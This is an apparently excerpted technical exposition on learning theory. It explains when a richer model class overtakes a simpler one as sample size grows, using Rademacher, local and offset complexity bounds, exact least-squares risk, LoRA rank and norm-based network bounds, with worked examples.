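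A commenter in the blog discussion *comparing bounds* (2010) calls this dependence on the measure of capacity an unavoidable "structural arbitrariness". The commenter imagines a linear classifier that also memorises a few training points, which changes its predictions on almost no new cases. A complexity measure might rate a quadratic classifier as simpler than this combination, but that is a weak reason to expect the quadratic classifier to predict better.

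### Crossing bounds and crossing risks

It is tempting to treat n* as the size at which the richer model starts to predict better. Written out, the argument is:

1. For every n, the average excess risk of ERM over F1 is at most a1 + 2C1/√n.
2. For every n, the average excess risk of ERM over F2 is at most a2 + 2C2/√n.
3. Above n*, the bound for F2 is lower than the bound for F1.
4. So above n*, ERM over F2 has the lower average excess risk.

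Statements 1 and 2 follow from the Rademacher theorem, and statement 3 is algebra. But statement 4 does not follow from them, because F1's error can be much smaller than its upper bound. The argument needs another premise about how far each error lies below its bound.

Let s1(n) and s2(n) be these distances, the slack in each bound. Since the bounds are equal at n*, the true errors differ there by exactly

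(average risk with F1) − (average risk with F2) = s2(n*) − s1(n*).

The true curves meet at n* only if both bounds exceed the true errors by the same amount there, which there is no general reason to expect. If both estimation errors are one third of their bounds, the richer model in the example with constants 1 and 4 is already ahead by 0.033 at 14,400 examples, and the true curves cross at 14,400/9 = 1,600.

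The true risk curves may not cross at all. In the earlier example, the answer is yes in 60% of cases and F1 contains only "always yes" and "always no". Suppose F2 adds 998 rules, one of which is always right while each of the others is wrong in 10% of cases, and ERM breaks ties in favour of the added rules. With the estimate √(ln N / 2) for N rules, the constants are 0.59 for F1 and 1.86 for F2. Δ is 0.4, so the bounds cross at about 40 examples. At 20 examples, the bound is lower for F1 (0.66) than for F2 (0.83). But the risk with F1 is at least 0.4 on every sample, because neither of its rules does better. The risk with F2 is at most 0.1 on every sample, because at least one added rule makes no training errors and ERM therefore always selects an added rule.

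The true crossing can also come later than n*. Let F1 contain one rule that is wrong in 42% of cases and 999 rules that are wrong in 90%. F2 adds one rule with an error rate of 40% and 999 rules with an error rate of 45%, and all the rules make their errors independently. The constants are 1.86 and 1.95, Δ is 0.02, and the bounds cross at about 83 examples. With 400 examples, ERM over F1 reliably picks the 42% rule, since the others have much higher training errors. But the lowest training error among the 999 rules with a 45% error rate is around 37%, which usually beats the best rule's training error of about 40%. ERM over F2 therefore has an average risk of about 0.44, worse than over F1, even though n is almost five times n*. The richer model overtakes only at roughly 1,200 examples. The bound for F1 is much looser than the bound for F2 here, because its complexity term includes 999 rules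 that ERM never chooses.

A reader's comment on the blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* illustrates the same problem with an absurd example. For a model with a parameter θ, 1 + θ² is always a valid upper bound on the error rate, and it is lowest at θ = 0 whatever the data. The commenter also warns that accepting only tight bounds would have ruled out many that helped in designing learning algorithms, even when their values exceeded 1. The commenter wants a formal test for when a bound is sensible to minimise.

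Neural networks show a similar failure in practice, with a different kind of bound. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) ranked pools of 48 trained networks by a score derived from an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. The tasks involved molecules, proteins and drug response, and most of the test data differed systematically from the training data. On the molecular tasks, higher scores went with larger generalisation gaps, with correlations of about 0.16 to 0.35 after controlling for architecture and learning rate. But the score did not reliably identify the best network. Error on new data is training error plus the gap, so even an accurate estimate of the gap can misrank networks whose training errors differ. On one protein task, the typical network chosen for its low score had 99.8% of its units inactive and gave nearly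 the same output for every input. Its squared error was low because predicting the training average was close to optimal under that shift, but it could not distinguish better protein variants from worse ones.

### A size that guarantees the richer class is ahead

Although n* guarantees nothing, a similar formula does. Since estimation error is never negative, the excess risk of the simpler model is at least a1, however lucky the sample. The average excess risk of the richer model is at most a2 + 2C2/√n. The richer model is therefore at least as good on average whenever a2 + 2C2/√n ≤ a1, which means

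n ≥ (2C2/Δ)².

This is the *guaranteed overtaking size*. With C2 = 4 and Δ = 0.05, it is (8/0.05)² = 25,600, the size at which the F2 bound in the table reaches 0.050. The guarantee also holds at every larger n, but it doesn't cover smaller sizes, where the richer model may or may not be ahead.

C1 does not appear in the guaranteed size because the comparison gives the simpler class its best case, an estimation error of zero. The guaranteed size is therefore (C2/(C2 − C1))² times n*. This factor is 1.8 for constants 1 and 4. For VC dimensions 10 and 1,000, it is 1.2, and the guaranteed size is 1.6 million. Constants 11 and 14 give the same n* as 1 and 4, which is 14,400, but the guaranteed size rises to 313,600. When two rich classes differ only slightly in capacity, a small n* is therefore a poor guide to the sample size at which the richer one is certain to win.

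The guarantee also has a version for a single training set. Since the simpler model's excess risk is at least a1 on every sample, the confidence term applies only to the richer model and no longer cancels. With δ = 0.05 the condition becomes

n ≥ ((2C2 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/Δ)²,

or about 45,900 examples in the running example. From that size on, the richer model is at least as good with probability at least 95%.

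*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses the same nesting step to combine the verdicts of many automated judges, such as language models, on which of two responses is better. Li proves that if a fitted function's risk is within ε of the best in the larger class, it is at most ε above the best in the smaller class, since the larger class contains the smaller one. For ERM, ε is twice the largest gap between risk and training error in the larger class. Without an approximation gap Δ, this shows only that the larger class does no worse in the limit. If Δ is known and positive, the larger class is guaranteed to have lower risk once ε falls below Δ.

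Li's measurements also show that a richer model can be ahead at small sample sizes. On four benchmarks, calibrated forecasts that used every judge beat forecasts from only the most accurate few at every number of labelled comparisons tested, starting from 20. On one benchmark, the full panel of 104 judges reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five needed more than 300. This is probably because Li's method gives almost no weight to a judge whose accuracy is still uncertain, so including more judges adds little estimation error.

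### Proving that the simpler class wins on little data

Proving that the simpler model is ahead at some n is harder. It requires an upper bound on the simpler model's error that is below a lower bound on the richer model's error, and Rademacher bounds give only upper bounds on estimation error.

The lower bound of Kontorovich and Pinelis holds for some data source, which can change with n and need not be the one an analyst faces. Even at the least favourable source, the richer class can have lower risk than the simpler one. Their limiting constant corresponds to d equally likely inputs, at each of which one label is slightly more likely than the other. With d = 1,000 and n = 20,000, the more common label at each input is correct 58.4% of the time in the worst case. ERM over all labellings then has an average risk of about 0.454, 0.038 above that of the best labelling. But if + is the more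 common label at half the inputs and − at the other half, a constant rule has a risk of 0.5, so the richer class still does better.

No lower bound of order 1/√n can hold for a fixed source at all sample sizes. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, showed that the average estimation error of ERM classifiers on any single source falls exponentially with n if the class is finite, and faster than 1/√n if it is infinite with finite VC dimension, with constants that depend on the source. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, considered all learning algorithms and proved that the best achievable rate for any class with more than one function is exponential, nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow. The √n in the formula for n* therefore describes a worst case over sources, while the learning curve for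 one source eventually drops well below a 1/√n curve.

Both true curves can be calculated when the source is fully specified. In this example, the 1,000 inputs are still equally likely, but the label is + with probability 55% at 900 of them and 45% at the other 100. F1 contains the two constant rules and F2 contains all labellings. The best constant rule, "always +", has a risk of 0.46 and the best labelling has a risk of 0.45, so Δ = 0.01. ERM over F2 takes a majority vote at each input. With 20,000 examples, about 20 per input, the vote is wrong at roughly a third of the inputs, and each wrong vote adds 0.10 to the risk at that input. The richer model's average risk is therefore 0.483, clearly higher than the simpler model's risk of about 0.46.

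The richer model catches up with the simpler one when the vote is wrong at only a tenth of the inputs, which takes about 164 examples per input, or 164,000 in all. The capacity constants are about 0.4 for the simpler class and 12.6 for the richer one, so the bounds cross at about 6 million examples, about 36 times the sample size at which the richer model catches up. At a million examples, the bound on the richer class's estimation error is still 0.025, while the true error is below 0.0001.

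### Bounds that cross twice or never

The formula for n* assumes that both estimation errors shrink at the same rate. More generally, the bounds may have the form a + c·n^(−α), with a different c and α for each class, and the crossing solves

Δ = c2·n^(−α2) − c1·n^(−α1).

This equation usually has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. One evaluates the difference between the two bounds on a grid of sample sizes, finds the intervals where its sign changes, and narrows each interval by repeated halving.

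The exponents differ when one class is much richer than the other. For functions on a three-dimensional cube whose output never changes faster than their input, the Rademacher complexity shrinks like n^(−1/3). If the bounds are a1 + 2n^(−1/2) and a2 + 2n^(−1/3) with Δ = 0.05, they cross at about 36,000 examples. The rates can also differ because only one class contains a rule that is always right. Hanneke and Xu list infinite classes, such as thresholds on the whole numbers, for which ERM reaches the rate 1/n when the class contains such a rule. Otherwise, the only guarantee is a rate faster than 1/√n.

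When the exponents of n differ, the bounds can cross more than once. Suppose a simple class has the bound a1 + 20/n and a richer one has the bound a2 + 1/√n, and let Δ = a1 − a2. If Δ = 0.01, the richer class has the lower bound up to about 760 examples, the simple class has it from there to about 5,240, and the richer class has it again beyond that. If Δ = 0.02, the richer class has the lower bound at every sample size.

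When the exponents are equal, the signs of Δ and of the capacity gap decide what happens.

| | C2 > C1 | C2 < C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Δ > 0 | One crossing, F2 lower above n* | F2 lower at every n |
| Δ = 0 | F1 lower at every n | F2 lower at every n |
| Δ < 0 | F1 lower at every n | One crossing, F1 lower above n* |

If Δ = 0, the difference between the bounds shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. As Δ approaches 0, the sample size at which the bounds cross grows without limit. With constants 1 and 4, they cross at 1.44 million examples when Δ = 0.005 and at 144 million when Δ = 0.0005. Even when Δ = 0, the richer class could have the lower true error at some sample sizes, since its estimation error is sometimes smaller.

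Δ can be negative only when the classes are not nested, as with decision trees and linear classifiers. For such classes, either one may have the smaller approximation error or the smaller complexity, and "richer" may not describe either. The formula for n* still gives the sample size at which the bounds cross, wherever the table shows a crossing. The guaranteed overtaking size also holds for any positive Δ, because its derivation does not assume that F1 lies inside F2. Both results require the same loss for both classes, since excess risks measured under different losses are not comparable.

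Classes that are not nested can also combine Δ > 0 with C2 < C1. A linear model with a million features and short weight vectors may have a capacity constant of 5, while one with ten features and long weight vectors has a constant of 10. If the class with a million features also contains the better predictor, its bound is lower at every sample size.

For nested classes, the complexity of F1 never exceeds that of F2, so if C2 < C1, the estimate for F1 is too high. If one proof gives 10 for F1 and another gives 5 for F2, the analyst can use 5 for both. The capacity gap in the bounds is then zero, so the richer class has the lower bound at every n for any positive Δ.

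## Faster rates and an exact crossover

The square in n* = (2(C2 − C1)/Δ)² comes from the slow 1/√n rate, but estimation error often shrinks faster. In least-squares regression with Gaussian features, each model's expected error has an exact formula, so we can calculate how much a faster rate changes the crossover.

### Five features against fifty

Suppose each input has 50 features, all independent standard normal variables, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The squared weights of the first five features add up to 1, and those of the other 45 add up to 0.1. F1 contains the linear functions of the first five features, and F2 contains the linear functions of all 50. F2 includes the true rule, so a2 = 0. The best function in F1 leaves out the signal in the other 45 features, which has variance 0.1, so Δ = 0.1.

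In F1, this omitted signal acts as extra noise because it is normal and independent of the five included features. Fitting either model is therefore the same kind of problem, with d features and noise variance s². For F1, d = 5 and s² = 1.1, and for F2, d = 50 and s² = 1.

Least squares is ERM for the squared loss. Its expected error on a new case is s² plus the average squared distance between the learned weights and the best ones. The error in a single weight depends on how much its feature varies in the sample in ways that the other d − 1 features cannot reproduce. This leftover variation is a sum of n − d + 1 squared standard normal variables, and the reciprocal of such a sum averages 1/(n − d − 1). Each weight therefore adds s²/(n − d − 1) to the error, and all d weights together give

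expected squared error = s² + d·s²/(n − d − 1) = s²(n − 1)/(n − d − 1).

Breiman and Freedman used this result, which holds for n > d + 1, in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (1983). A later section covers regressions with fewer examples than features, which behave differently.

| n | Five features | Fifty features |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.202 | 6.556 |
| 100 | 1.159 | 2.020 |
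| 501 | 1.111 | 1.111 |
| 2,000 | 1.103 | 1.026 |

The curves meet where 1.1(n − 51) = n − 6, which gives n = 501. For general dimensions d1 and d2, the same algebra gives

n* = d2 + 1 + (noise variance/omitted signal)(d2 − d1) = 51 + 10 × 45 = 501.

This crossing is between exact risks, averaged over training sets. It moves to a sample size of 951 if the omitted signal is 0.05 instead of 0.1, and to 1,851 if the noise variance is 4.

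The example assumes that the true relation is linear in the fifty features, that the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere, and that the features are jointly normal. The features may be correlated, in which case the omitted signal is the part of the omitted features' contribution that the five included features cannot predict. Real data rarely meet all these conditions, and an analyst would not know the omitted signal in advance.

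### The Rademacher bound for the same regression

Unlike ordinary least squares, Rademacher bounds require limits on the slope of the loss and the length of the weight vector. The squared loss gets steeper as the residual grows, so the calculation clips residuals at ±3. The slope is then at most 6, which is the L in the contraction lemma. The best weight vectors have lengths 1 and √1.1 ≈ 1.049, and the calculation generously assumes that the analyst knows both lengths.

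The inputs have root mean square length √5 in F1 and √50 in F2. The estimate BX/√n for linear functions, multiplied by 6, gives

C1 = 6 × 1 × √5 ≈ 13.4 and C2 = 6 × 1.049 × √50 ≈ 44.5.

With Δ = 0.1, the bounds cross at (2 × 31.1/0.1)², or about 386,000 examples, roughly 770 times the true crossover. They guarantee that the richer model overtakes the simpler one by 792,000 examples. The exact formula guarantees this by n = 551, where the richer model's excess risk, 50/(n − 51), falls to 0.1.

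The two calculations are not perfectly matched, because the bound applies to ERM with clipped residuals and limited weights, while the exact formula applies to ordinary least squares. Clipping also shrinks the approximation gap slightly, to about 0.096, and using that figure would move the point where the bounds cross to about 415,000.

The factor of 770 is the product 4 × 36 × 5.4, and each part has its own cause.

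The factor 2 in the theorem contributes a factor of 4 to n*, because the formula for n* squares it. No general theorem can drop the factor 2.

The contraction lemma uses the steepest slope of the loss, 6, for every example, and this slope enters the crossing sample size squared, as 36. The slope at a residual r is 2|r|, so with noise variance 1 its root mean square is only about 2. Using 2 instead of 6 would cut the crossing sample size by a factor of nine. The slope reaches 6 only when the residual is as large as 3, which happens in about one case in 370.

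Even without the multipliers 2 and 6, the bounds would cross at about 2,700 examples, 5.4 times the true crossover, because their estimation errors shrink like √(d/n) while the true ones shrink like d/n. The complexity of F2 is computed over every weight vector of length up to 1.049, and the vectors that best match random signs point in directions unrelated to the true weights. Least squares ends up close to the true weights. With 10,000 examples, its average squared distance from them is 0.005, while the class allows squared lengths up to 1.1.

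The multipliers 4 and 36 don't depend on the gap, but the part due to the rate grows as the gap shrinks. In the table, only the omitted signal varies, and the first five features keep the same signal.

| Δ | Exact crossover | Crossing of the Rademacher bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 501 | 386,000 | 770 |
| 0.05 | 951 | 1.45 million | 1,500 |
| 0.025 | 1,851 | 5.6 million | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 4,551 | 34 million | 7,500 |

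Better constants would therefore not fix the bound, because the slow rate is the main source of error when two models are close in quality.

### Counting only the functions near the best one

*Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) gives error bounds that can shrink faster than 1/√n, the limit for bounds based on the whole class. It builds on Koltchinskii and Panchenko's idea of measuring the complexity of only the functions near the best one.

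This gives a faster rate only under a condition on the *excess loss* of a function f, which is its loss on an example minus the loss of the best function g on the same example. The variance of the excess loss must be at most Vρ, where V is a constant and ρ is the average excess loss, also called the excess risk of f relative to g. Functions nearly as good as g then have nearly the same losses as g on most examples, so a training sample gives a much more precise estimate of the difference in risk than of either risk alone.

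In the regression with fifty features, the variance of the excess loss is exactly 4ρ + 2ρ². At ρ = 0.01 the variance is about 0.04, so V is only slightly above 4 for functions near the best one.

The faster rate comes, roughly, from repeatedly tightening a bound on the excess risk. If the learned function's excess risk is at most ρ, its excess loss has variance at most Vρ. In a class with d parameters, the functions within that variance limit have a complexity of about √(Vρd/n), which gives a new bound on the excess risk, up to a constant factor. With V = 1, d/n = 0.01 and a starting value of ρ = 1, successive rounds give 0.1, 0.032, 0.018 and 0.013. The sequence converges to 0.01, which is the *fixed point* Vd/n, the value that the calculation maps to itself. Koltchinskii and Panchenko had used such an iteration for problems where some function makes no errors.

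Bartlett and colleagues solve for the fixed point directly, without iterating. They take a function ψ(r) that bounds V times the complexity of the functions whose excess loss has variance at most r, and require that ψ(r)/√r never increases as r grows. The equation ψ(r) = r then has exactly one positive solution, r*. With high probability, the excess risk of ERM relative to g is at most a multiple of r*/V, plus a confidence term of order 1/n. The multiple is 704 in one version of the theorem and close to 6 in another, which enlarges the class slightly by adding scaled-down copies of its functions.

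The variance condition holds for squared loss when the functions and outcomes are bounded and the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. It also holds for any loss between 0 and 1 if some function in the class has zero risk. In the zero-risk case, ERM over a class of VC dimension d has risk of order d ln(n/d)/n.

In classification with noisy labels, V depends on how close the labels are to coin flips. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the more common label at each input had probability 55%. Predicting the less common label at a fraction q of the inputs raises the risk by 0.1q, while the excess loss can have variance as large as q, so V is about 10. Ignoring constants, 10d/n is smaller than √(d/n) only when n exceeds 100d, which is 100,000 examples for d = 1,000. This threshold is even higher when the labels are closer to coin flips. If the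 labels can be arbitrarily close to coin flips, no single V works for every source.

### A linear law for the crossover

If both estimation errors have bounds of the form kd/n, with the same constant k, the bounds cross at

n* = k(d2 − d1)/Δ.

Halving Δ now doubles the crossover sample size, whereas it quadruples it under the slow-rate formula. The exact regression formula has the same form, with k equal to the noise variance, plus an added d2 + 1. That term matters little when Δ is small.

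The crossover is also linear in the capacity gap, whereas the slow-rate formula squares the gap. But the two formulas measure capacity on different scales. The fast-rate formula uses the dimension d, and the slow-rate formula uses a constant C that typically grows like √d. If the simpler class has negligible capacity, squaring C2 gives a multiple of d2, so both crossovers grow in proportion to the richer model's dimension. The two crossovers always depend differently on Δ.

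Fast-rate bounds are still upper bounds, so the sample size at which they cross need not be where the richer model overtakes the simpler one. The crossing point is also proportional to the constant k. For 5 and 50 features with Δ = 0.1, the bounds cross at 450 examples if k = 1, but at 45,000 if the proof only gives k = 100.

### Subtracting a quadratic penalty

Local complexity requires the analyst to find the right neighbourhood and then solve for the fixed point. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, reach the same rates in one step. For functions h that are differences between members of the class and g, they define the *offset Rademacher complexity* as the average over random signs of

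max over h of (1/n) × sum over i of [σᵢh(xᵢ) − c·h(xᵢ)²],

where c is a positive constant. A function far from g may match the signs well, but it also pays a penalty that grows with the square of its distance. No one has to choose a neighbourhood, because the penalty rules out distant functions automatically.

With a single feature, h(x) = wx, and the sum equals wS − cw²Q, where S = σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ and Q = x₁² + … + xₙ². The best weight is S/(2cQ), and the maximum is S²/(4cQ). Since the signs are independent, S² averages to Q, so the average maximum is 1/(4c), and dividing by n gives 1/(4cn). The same calculation with d features gives d/(4cn), provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others on the sample. This holds without any limit on the weights, whereas the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the same class is infinite because scaling up the weights can make the correlation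 with the signs arbitrarily large.

The penalty term comes from the geometry of least squares. In a convex class, the training error of any function exceeds that of the ERM solution by at least the average squared distance between their predictions on the sample. Liang and colleagues use this surplus to offset the random fluctuations. Non-convex classes may lack the surplus, so Liang and colleagues use a two-step method that runs ERM once, then minimises training error again over all weighted averages of the first solution and one other function in the class. The resulting surplus is at least 1/18 as large as in the convex case.

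For a correctly specified linear regression with noise variance σ², local Rademacher complexity gives an estimation error of order σ²d/n, which matches the exact formula up to a constant. Unlike the exact formula, it also covers classes without a finite dimension. The size of such a class is measured by the number of functions needed to approximate every function in it to within ε. If the logarithm of that number grows like ε^(−p), the error shrinks like n^(−2/(2+p)) for p below 2, and like n^(−1/p) for p above 2. For functions on an interval whose output never changes faster than their input, p = 1, and the rate improves from n^(−1/2) to n^(−2/3). For such functions on a three-dimensional cube, p = 3, and the rate is n^(−1/3), the same as ordinary Rademacher complexity gives.

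These are all upper bounds, and proving that the simpler model predicts better on little data requires a lower bound for the richer one. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) show in *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity* that such bounds were hard to prove for squared loss because the functions that the fat-shattering dimension guarantees may lie much further from their reference levels than the required γ/2. This extra distance is harmless for ordinary Rademacher complexity, where it only improves the match with the signs, but for offset complexity the quadratic penalty on it can cancel the whole lower bound.

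Their *gapped dimension* is defined by functions that come close to one of two chosen values at each point, with the two values at least α apart. If this dimension grows at least like α^(−p) as α shrinks, then for some choice of inputs and reference levels the offset complexity per example is at least of order n^(−2/(p+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For p below 2, this matches the upper bound's rate. They apply the result to a game in which a forecaster knows the inputs in advance and predicts the outcomes one at a time. Like the VC lower bounds, this lower bound concerns only the least favourable case. For classes of finite dimension, p is 0 and the bound is only of order 1/n with no factor d, which is too weak to separate 5 features from 50.

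### When the data have heavy tails

Rademacher complexities can be much larger when features take extreme values than when they are Gaussian. Bartl and Mendelson (2026), in *Do We Really Need the Rademacher Complexities?*, study squared loss over convex classes when the data may contain such values. As n grows, a suitably scaled sum of randomly signed values becomes closer to normal, so each Rademacher complexity has a Gaussian counterpart that depends only on the variances and covariances of the functions. With heavy tails and a moderate n, this counterpart can be far smaller than the Rademacher complexity. They prove that a learner can still reach the error level set by the Gaussian counterpart.

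The learner also needs to know the typical distance between any two functions in the class to within a constant factor. In linear regression, a rough estimate of the features' covariance matrix is enough. In addition, the fourth moments must be within a constant factor of the squared variances.

The learning procedure splits the sample in half. It uses the first half to roughly estimate every function's risk and discard the clearly bad ones, and the second half to compare the remaining functions in pairs. It estimates means with methods that a few extreme values cannot distort, such as the median of several group averages, instead of the plain average. It then selects a function that performs better than, or nearly as well as, every other remaining function.

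In one linear regression problem with d features, this takes on the order of ln d examples, while the Rademacher-based estimate is at least of order d^(1/4). For d = 10¹², ln d is about 28 and d^(1/4) is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Bartl and Mendelson describe the procedure as computationally infeasible, and note that ERM is far from optimal on heavy-tailed data. The result therefore doesn't move the crossover between two models fitted by least squares. It does show that the crossover depends on the learning method as well as the model classes, and that a better method could let the richer class overtake the simpler one at a much smaller sample size. The procedure would change almost nothing in the regression with 5 and 50 features, because those features are normal. Multiplying a normal variable by a random sign leaves its distribution unchanged, so the Rademacher complexity of the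 features already equals its Gaussian version.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

The linear law also appears in work on adapting pretrained language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's d × d weight matrix and learns a correction, the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix. The correction has rank at most r and about 2rd trainable parameters instead of d². Corrections of rank at most 4 are a subset of those of rank at most 8, so the classes are nested.

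*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) uses local Rademacher complexity to bound the estimation error of ERM by a constant times rd ln n/n. The theorem assumes a bounded loss with limited slope, bounded inputs, and an ideal correction whose rank r* is at most r. It also assumes that the risk rises quadratically around that correction, which supplies the variance condition. Without this last assumption, only the slow rate √(rd ln n/n) remains.

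In one of Arunan J's worked examples, d = 512 and the ideal correction has rank 8, with eight equally strong components. If the unknown constant is 1, each unit of rank up to 8 removes 0.5 of approximation error and adds about 512/n of estimation error, so rank 8 overtakes every lower rank at 512/0.5 = 1,024 examples. Increasing the rank beyond 8 only adds estimation error.

The proven constant starts at 2¹⁵ = 32,768, so with d = 64, r = 4 and every other constant equal to 1, the bound falls below 1 only at about 160 million examples. The proof also assumes that any mixture of a correction with the ideal one has rank r, but its rank can be as high as r + r*. Since that is at most 2r, fixing this would probably increase the bound by only another constant factor.

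Arunan J also states a lower bound of order rd/n for any learner restricted to rank r, even when the ideal correction has a smaller rank r*. This conflicts with another theorem in the same paper, where a learner that penalises the size of the correction's components achieves a rate of order r*d/n. The proof of the lower bound uses ideal corrections of rank r, so it supports the bound only when r* = r.

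A simulation with d = 64, an ideal rank of 4 and 2,000 examples agrees with the general pattern. The unpenalised learner, a simple approximation to ERM, had its lowest excess risk, 0.334, at rank 4. At rank 32 its excess risk was 1.831, or 5.5 times as high, against a predicted ratio of 8. Even at rank 6 it was 0.539, slightly worse than the 0.5 from making no correction. The penalised learner's excess risk was 0.265 at every rank from 4 to 32, so with that method the higher ranks need no extra data to catch up with rank 4.

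The experiments with real models are weaker evidence. They consist of 168 short training runs on 500 examples each, with two small language models of 66 and 125 million parameters. The models either judged the sentiment of a sentence or decided whether two sentences were paraphrases. In two of the three settings, the validation loss was significantly higher at rank 128 than at the best rank. For the larger model on sentiment, the loss rose from 0.271 to 0.642 and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. But the smaller model's loss on the same task was 0.403 at both rank 1 and rank 64, while an error proportional to rank would have grown 64-fold. The jump at rank 128 could also reflect unstable training, since every rank used the same learning rate. Because all the runs used 500 examples, they do not show how the best rank changes with more data.

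### A crossover measured in description length

Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, derive a linear crossover with no unknown constant by comparing the two models on a different basis. The simpler models respect a symmetry of the task, for example by giving the same answer when the input is rotated, while the richer models need not.

The symmetric class can have a higher risk because a symmetry groups input directions into blocks, and a symmetric model must use all of a block or none of it. In one example, the blocks have sizes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the model can use six directions. An unrestricted model takes the six strongest and captures a signal of 3.64. The best symmetric model takes the blocks of sizes 1 and 3, leaves two directions unused and captures 2.92. In the Gaussian problem, the risk gap δ is the difference in captured signal divided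 by twice the noise variance, which is 0.36 in this example when the noise variance is 1. δ plays the role of Δ, except that it compares the two classes under logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the actual outcome.

The criterion adds two costs, both measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. One is the length of a description of the model class, and the other is n times the lowest risk in the class. If the symmetric class saves B nats in its description, the unrestricted class has the lower total exactly when nδ exceeds B, so

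n* = B/δ.

If symmetry saves 90 nats in the example above, the totals are equal at 250 examples. If the available directions exactly fill the strongest blocks, δ is zero and the symmetric class is preferable at every n.

The formula is exact because the criterion leaves out estimation error. It uses the lowest risk in each class, as if the learner already knew the best function, and a fixed penalty B takes the place of estimation error. Chlon and Chlon state that the identity holds only for this criterion. Their experiments trained small attention components, the parts of a language model that compare pairs of words, on fresh simulated data at every step. Under squared error, the trained components broke the symmetry at the predicted sizes, which supports the theory behind δ. The experiments cannot test n* because their data were unlimited.

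They also give a version for actual learning algorithms, which predict each new example after training on the earlier ones and add up the losses. The difference between the two totals is nδ − B plus a correction for how the models performed while they were still learning. This correction can be large because the total includes the richer model's early mistakes. In the regression with 5 and 50 features, the richer model has the lower expected error from 501 examples on. If both models start predicting at 52 examples, the smallest size at which the formula works for 50 features, the richer model's total squared error stays higher until about 4,260 examples.

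## What the gap in capacity measures

The crossover formulas take the capacity of each class as given. In the regressions with 5 and 50 features, dimension was the natural measure of capacity. But analysts also call a model richer because it has larger weights or more layers, or because it can reproduce more labellings. The choice of measure can change the size of the capacity gap, and even its sign.

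### Four measures on one pair of linear models

Suppose two classes of linear classifiers predict the same ±1 label from different features, so neither class contains the other. All inputs have length 1. The first class uses ten features, and the component of its input along one direction is 0.05 times the label, but with the wrong sign in 5% of cases. The second uses 1,000 features, and the component of its input along one direction is always 0.2 times the label. The other components carry no information about the label. The best ten-feature rule therefore errs in 5% of cases and the best 1,000-feature rule never errs, so Δ = 0.05.

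The models have capacities of 10 and 1,000 when measured by *parameter count*. With the fast-rate formula and k = 1, the bounds cross at 990/0.05 = 19,800 examples.

The *VC dimension* of a linear classifier without an intercept equals its number of features, so the two VC dimensions here are also 10 and 1,000. But as calculated earlier, the slow-rate formula gives a crossing at 1.3 million examples for these dimensions.

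Doubling every weight changes no classification, so weight length is meaningful only relative to the *margin*, the amount by which the output is on the correct side of zero. With weights of length 1, the best rules have margins of 0.05 and 0.2. They need weights of length 20 and 5 to reach a margin of 1, which gives the lowest possible ramp loss. The capacity constants BX/γ are therefore 20 and 5, and Δ is still 0.05 under the ramp loss.

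| Measure | Ten features | 1,000 features | Crossing of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, fast rate | 10 | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| VC dimension, slow rate | 10 | 1,000 | 1.3 million |
| Weight length at margin 1 | 20 | 5 | None: 1,000 features lower at every n |

The difference in the last row is in the Rademacher complexity itself, not just in the estimates. For inputs of length 1 from any distribution, the complexity of linear functions with weight vectors of length at most B lies between 0.71B/√n and B/√n. The complexity is therefore at least 14.1/√n for the ten-feature class and at most 5/√n for the class with a hundred times as many parameters.

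In this example the norm gives the right answer. If the uninformative components point evenly in all directions, a learner can flip the sign of the inputs with negative labels and then average all the inputs. After ten examples with 1,000 features, this rule misclassifies fewer than one new case in 10,000, while no ten-feature rule has an error rate below 5%. The useful measure is the one that matches the restriction on the learner, so the dimension was the better guide in the earlier regression, where least squares put no limit on the weights.

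### Norm and margin bounds for networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) point out in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* that standard networks can fit any labels on the training set, so an analysis based only on the number of labellings cannot distinguish them from the class of all functions. Their bound depends instead on the size of the weights.

A network with L layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a fixed function to each coordinate, and repeats. Let sᵢ be the *spectral norm* of the i-th matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Let bᵢ be the sum of the lengths of the rows of the difference between that matrix and a reference matrix chosen in advance. If the fixed functions never change faster than their inputs, the capacity constant is, up to constants and logarithms,

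(X/γ) × (s₁s₂…s_L) × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

X/γ is the same ratio of input length to margin as in the linear case. The product of spectral norms limits how fast the output can change with the input, and replaces the weight length B. The last factor measures how far each layer is from its reference matrix, which can be zero or, for networks whose layers make small corrections to their input, the identity. The network's width enters only through a logarithm.

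The margin and the product of norms must appear together in the bound. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives a rescaling argument for this. Doubling all the weights of a ten-layer network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplies every margin by 1,024. A bound that used the margin alone would improve even though the network's predictions are the same. The product of norms grows by the same factor, so the ratio of margin to product does not change.

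Bartlett and colleagues tested this ratio on AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the norm factors they were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels. The product of norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed this growth. So the ratio tracks how hard the data are to fit, although the experiment doesn't test whether the bound is numerically close to the gap.

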